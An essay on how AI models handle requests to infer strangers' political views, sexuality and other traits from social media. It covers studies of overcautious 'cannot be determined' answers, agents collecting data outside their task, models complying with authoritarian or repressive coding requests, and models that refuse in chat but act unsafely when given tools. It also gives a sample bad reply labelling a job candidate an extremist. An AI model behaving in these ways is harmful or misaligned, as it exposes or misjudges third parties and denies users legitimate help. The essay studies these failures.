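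Compliance also varies between developers' models. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 authoritarian requests, including one to find a company's critics in its user data and target them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request in which the aim was stated directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. OpenAI's model did much better than ChatGPT did in Hussain's study. One likely reason is that the repressive purpose was explicit in Hall's direct requests, while many of Hussain's read like ordinary technical work.

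Nobody seems to have tested how today's assistants respond when a user lists the accounts a stranger follows and asks what the stranger believes. The models in the accuracy studies did guess when researchers asked them to, even about suspended accounts.

### Four positions

If a user asks an assistant whether a colleague is gay, a correct guess exposes something the colleague may have chosen not to share, and a wrong guess gives the user a false belief about the colleague. A more accurate model would misjudge fewer people but expose more, so accuracy alone can't determine whether an assistant should answer.

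**Refusing every inference about a sensitive attribute** avoids both harms. It also works when users lie, because a stalker who claims to be a researcher is refused like everyone else. The assistant has to refuse in every case, though. If it was asked whether a colleague is gay, and it said "no" when the colleague seemed straight but refused to answer when the colleague seemed gay, the user could infer the answer from the refusal.

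The rule's main drawback is that it blocks people with good reasons to ask, such as researchers studying polarisation or people who want to know what their own posts reveal. It also leaves users' existing beliefs unchanged, even when a careful answer might have persuaded someone that a single follow doesn't prove support for terrorism. And it doesn't cover some of the most damaging judgements, such as "disloyal" and "unstable", because they are not on the usual lists of sensitive attributes.

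Tests by Anthropic show that AI models can be too cautious in answering questions about people. The tests use short passages about two people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and ask a question such as who was forgetful. Only some of the passages contain the answer. When the answer was missing, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered "cannot be determined" 98.6% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 (97.5%). But when the passage did contain the answer, Sonnet 5 was right only 72.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from wrongly answering "cannot be determined".

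Sonnet 5 was also slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype. If the passage says that the 22-year-old forgot people's names, that answer leaves the stereotype of forgetful old people unchallenged. The model had the opposite fault in conversations about mental health, where it more often introduced a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user had not mentioned. Training a model to be more cautious in general may therefore not teach it to recognize when it has enough evidence.

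**Answering whenever the material is public** is appealing because the user could read the same posts without help. Sherman objects that some public material is much harder to find than other public material. A paper record in a government office is public, but finding it takes a visit and some idea of where the person lives. Once a company has put the record online under the person's name, anyone can find it in seconds. An inferred belief is even less public, because the person published only the posts it was inferred from.

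Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who considered profiling more invasive when it involved inference than when it only retrieved stated facts, and more invasive still when it combined several sources. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information violates privacy at all. Whether information is public also has no bearing on the accuracy of inferences from it, since a public post can be as ambiguous as a private one.

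**Answering with stated uncertainty** deals better with wrong guesses and can correct a user who reads too much into a signal. But it does little to protect the person being profiled from exposure. Telling a hostile parent that a teenager is "60% likely" to be gay could do as much harm as stating it as fact. The figure may have no calculation behind it, and the user may leave out the uncertainty when repeating the answer to someone else.

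**Deciding by purpose, target and consequence** would let an assistant discuss a senator's record but decline to guess a neighbour's religion. But the assistant usually can't check the purpose. Futurism found that Grok gave advice to a user who presented himself as a stalker, while four other chatbots declined. It noted that a real predator would be unlikely to describe himself that way. Judging each case also makes answers less predictable, so two users with the same good reason may get different replies.

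Hall describes a broader disagreement about whether models should judge the purpose of a request at all. One side holds that as models do more of people's work, they need good values, or they will become tools for anyone who wants to do harm. The other side replies that the same request can serve ordinary administration or repression, depending on context the model can't see. On this view, models that refused anything open to misuse would be useless to legitimate institutions, and private companies would be overruling elected governments. Hall thinks both sides are partly right.

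The fourth position is still the best of these, provided that the assistant gives the user's stated purpose the least weight. An assistant can usually tell whether the target is a public official or a private person, and what is likely to happen to them if the user acts on the answer. When it can't verify the purpose, it can choose a reply that would do little harm if the user were lying. For example, it can explain that three follows don't reveal someone's politics, which is useful to an honest manager but gives a stalker almost nothing.

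### Six requests

The table applies the first three positions literally to six requests. Each position gives at least one answer that most people would probably reject.

| Request | Refuse sensitive inferences | Answer if public | Answer with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do my own posts reveal about my politics? | Refuses | Answers, but only from public posts | Answers |
| What has this senator said about abortion? | Answers, because it needs no inference | Answers | Answers |
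| Which party do the authors of these anonymised posts support? | Refuses | Answers if the posts were public | Answers, with an error rate |
| Is this message from my former partner a threat? | Answers, because a threat is not a listed trait | Refuses, because the message is private | Answers |
| Which party does my neighbour support, judging by who they follow? | Refuses | Answers | Answers "probably" |
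| Which of these applicants is the most loyal? | Answers, because loyalty is not a listed trait | Answers from public profiles | Answers, with confidence scores |

An assistant should help people understand their own profiles, because they have consented and may need the answer to protect themselves. Khan and colleagues found that their system's inferences failed much more often when they deleted the posts it had cited as evidence than when they deleted other posts. An assistant that links each guess to particular posts can therefore show users which ones to remove. Some users will paste in somebody else's posts and call them their own, and the assistant often can't tell. It can limit the damage by explaining what a stranger might conclude from each post, rightly or wrongly, without claiming to know what the author believes. Refusing to tell people their own phone number, as Grok did, harms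 them much less than refusing to explain their profile, because they already know the number.

Questions about a politician's stated views are the easiest. The assistant should answer with quotations, dates and votes, and note any change of position. Voters need this information, and politicians make such statements to be judged on them. Treating any mention of a named person's politics as profiling would protect the powerful. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports a related problem in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten commercial models to write material critical of political leaders, and they were more than twice as likely to refuse when the regime was repressive. Questions about the same politician's undisclosed illness or sexuality are different, because the politician has made no statement to report.

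The assistant can label the posts in an anonymised research sample if the researcher wants totals and will check some labels by hand to measure the error. It should first point out that removing names may not be enough, since anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find its author. Paraphrasing published examples and deleting the individual labels after counting would reduce that risk.

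Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 built a taxonomy for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. The refusal was sensible in the test, where a simulated user was trying to steer the model towards harm. In political research, however, classifying posts may be the whole task. Refusing only to apply the taxonomy also gives limited protection, because the user can give it to another model. It matters more whether the labels will be attached to identifiable people.

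An assistant needs to take a different kind of care when a user shares a worrying message from someone they know, such as a former partner who writes, "You'll regret this when I see you." Refusing to discuss the sender's intentions could leave the user in danger, and offering harmless interpretations could falsely reassure them. The assistant should take the message seriously, because a false alarm may only lead to an unnecessary phone call, while false reassurance could lead to someone's death. It should say plainly that it can't know what the sender will do. It can ask about earlier violence, stalking, access to weapons and whether the sender knows where the user is, but it doesn't need to diagnose the sender. It should suggest keeping the message and contacting the police or a domestic violence service, or calling an emergency number if the danger is immediate.

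If a user asks which party a neighbour supports, the assistant should decline to guess from the accounts the neighbour follows. The neighbour has no say in it, and the user loses little by not knowing. If the user is curious, the assistant can explain in general terms why people follow politicians they don't support. If the neighbour has written "I vote Green" in their profile, the assistant can repeat that public statement, because doing so requires no inference. A user who is planning a dinner and wants to avoid an argument can get advice without knowing how anybody votes.

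Ranking applicants by loyalty is the worst of the six requests. "Loyal" could mean staying in the job, obeying instructions or never criticising the company, and nobody has a record of any of these for people who have not started work. A ranking also forces the assistant to invent differences, because it must put one applicant ahead of another even when both have provided the same evidence. The assistant should decline to rank them and ask what problem the employer wants to solve. If staff leave quickly, the assistant can help write interview questions about what applicants want from the job, or help find out why the last few people left.

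### A manager's question

Suppose the invented Twitter user now applies for a job as a hotel receptionist, and the account hasn't changed since 2019. A manager tells an assistant that the candidate follows Donald Trump, Starbucks and LeBron James, pastes in the two posts with their dates, and asks whether the candidate is an extremist. A poor answer might read as follows.

> This profile shows some signs of right-wing extremism. The candidate follows Donald Trump, shares content about border policy and mocks elected senators, which suggests hostility towards democratic institutions. I put the risk at about 60%. You may want to check their other accounts and their friends before deciding.

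Almost every step is wrong. Following Trump was common in 2019, when he was president. The assistant treats a newspaper's headline as the candidate's opinion and assumes that the post about senators is sarcastic. It ignores Starbucks and James, presumably because they don't fit its conclusion. It never defines "extremist" and gives no basis for the 60%. It ends by encouraging the manager to collect more of the same weak evidence, about the candidate's friends as well.

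A bare refusal, such as "I can't assess people's political views", would avoid these mistakes. But the manager may think the assistant found something, and would still have no better way to choose a receptionist. A better answer might read as follows.

> I can't tell from this whether the candidate is an extremist, and nothing you've pasted is evidence that they are. The account follows Donald Trump, Starbucks and LeBron James. One post from 2019 says, "Another triumph for our brilliant senators." The other repeats a newspaper headline about border policy without comment. Neither post threatens anyone or supports violence. Anything beyond that is guesswork. People follow a president because they like him, dislike him or want the news. The post about senators could be sincere or sarcastic, and someone who shares a headline may only think the story is important. All of this is also several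 years old. I'd leave the account out of your decision. Depending on where you are, rejecting someone for their politics may also be illegal. If you're worried about how a receptionist would treat guests, you could ask every candidate to describe a time they dealt with a difficult customer, and ask their referees about it too. I can write the questions. If you've seen an actual threat, I'd show the exact words to HR or the police.

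In the first sentence, the assistant doesn't call the candidate harmful or harmless, because five scraps of an account can't show either. It reports the posts before interpreting them, so the manager can see where the evidence ends and the interpretation begins. Making a model list its evidence may also reduce unsupported claims, as the MirageBench experiment suggested. The assistant offers innocent readings to show that the posts are ambiguous, without claiming that any of them is true.

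The reply also avoids accusing the manager of anything. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models refused harmful requests. The models gave ethical reasons in 70% of refusals, and only 1% were based on a limit in what the model could do or know. In 39%, the model offered a safer alternative. The paper also cites earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. The requests in the 2026 study included violent crimes, for which moral disapproval is easier to justify than it is for the manager's question. A manager who is nervous about a new employee has probably not considered how little a follow reveals, and a lecture on privacy might end the conversation before the manager reads the useful part.

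If the manager replies, "Just give me your best guess," the assistant should repeat its answer more briefly. It has no further evidence, so a guess could only reflect what it generally associates with people who follow Trump.

Some people will find the better answer evasive, and an assistant that always finds innocent explanations would be useless for spotting real danger. The reply should therefore depend on the evidence. If one of the posts said, "I'm going to burn that hotel down on Friday," the assistant should quote it first, say that it reads as a threat to a particular place at a particular time, and tell the manager to contact the police. It might mention that the post could be a joke, but it should not advise ignoring it. The manager still would not need the word "extremist", because the threat is the reason to act whatever the candidate's politics.

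### Assistants inside a screening pipeline

The better answer is useful only if somebody reads it. An agent in a screening pipeline might instead receive 2,000 applications and a form on which it must mark each applicant's extremism risk as "low", "medium" or "high". The form has no room to quote a post or explain the ways it could be read. Even an agent that has judged the evidence correctly must then choose a label that the evidence does not support. "Low" is also a claim about the person, and the next program may rank a "low" applicant below one whose account nobody could find.

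Leaving the box empty can be just as harmful if the next program treats a blank as a warning. The designers should remove the question. If they keep it for direct threats, they should add an answer such as "no relevant evidence", which later steps must ignore. An agent that declines to score one applicant should decline to score all of them. If it declined only when it found something political, the employer could tell from the missing scores which applicants had political accounts.

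The manager's assistant saw only what the manager pasted, but agents also collect information themselves. An agent sent to confirm an applicant's degree might open a personal page and come back with the applicant's religion. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that they often acquired information outside the scope of their task, at rates of up to 52%. Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to acquire more unnecessary information. Telling an agent to respect privacy reduced the risk by less than half. Limiting which sites and files it can open would be more dependable.

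An AI model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it can use software tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five open models with access to such tools took unsafe actions on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. If a chatbot refuses an employer's test request to rank people by loyalty, the employer should therefore repeat the test in the finished system and check what the agent does.

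A pipeline can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. One agent collects posts, another summarises them, and a third sorts a column of numbers without being told that they measure loyalty. In Hall's hardest test, the models received routine programming requests inside software with a plainly authoritarian purpose, and all five complied almost every time. Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted every direct request, added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to users it had identified as critics of the company.

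That failure seems partly avoidable, because the purpose was visible in the code. In one rare case, Opus 4.6 did refuse to improve a program for identifying political dissidents. An agent may have better evidence of purpose than a chat assistant, because it can read its operator's instructions and the surrounding software instead of relying on what a stranger says. Hall argues that models should be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws, regulators and contracts should decide when they act on that knowledge. In a hiring pipeline, an agent could finish comparing the applicants' qualifications, leave out the loyalty column for every applicant, and tell the person in charge what it omitted and why.
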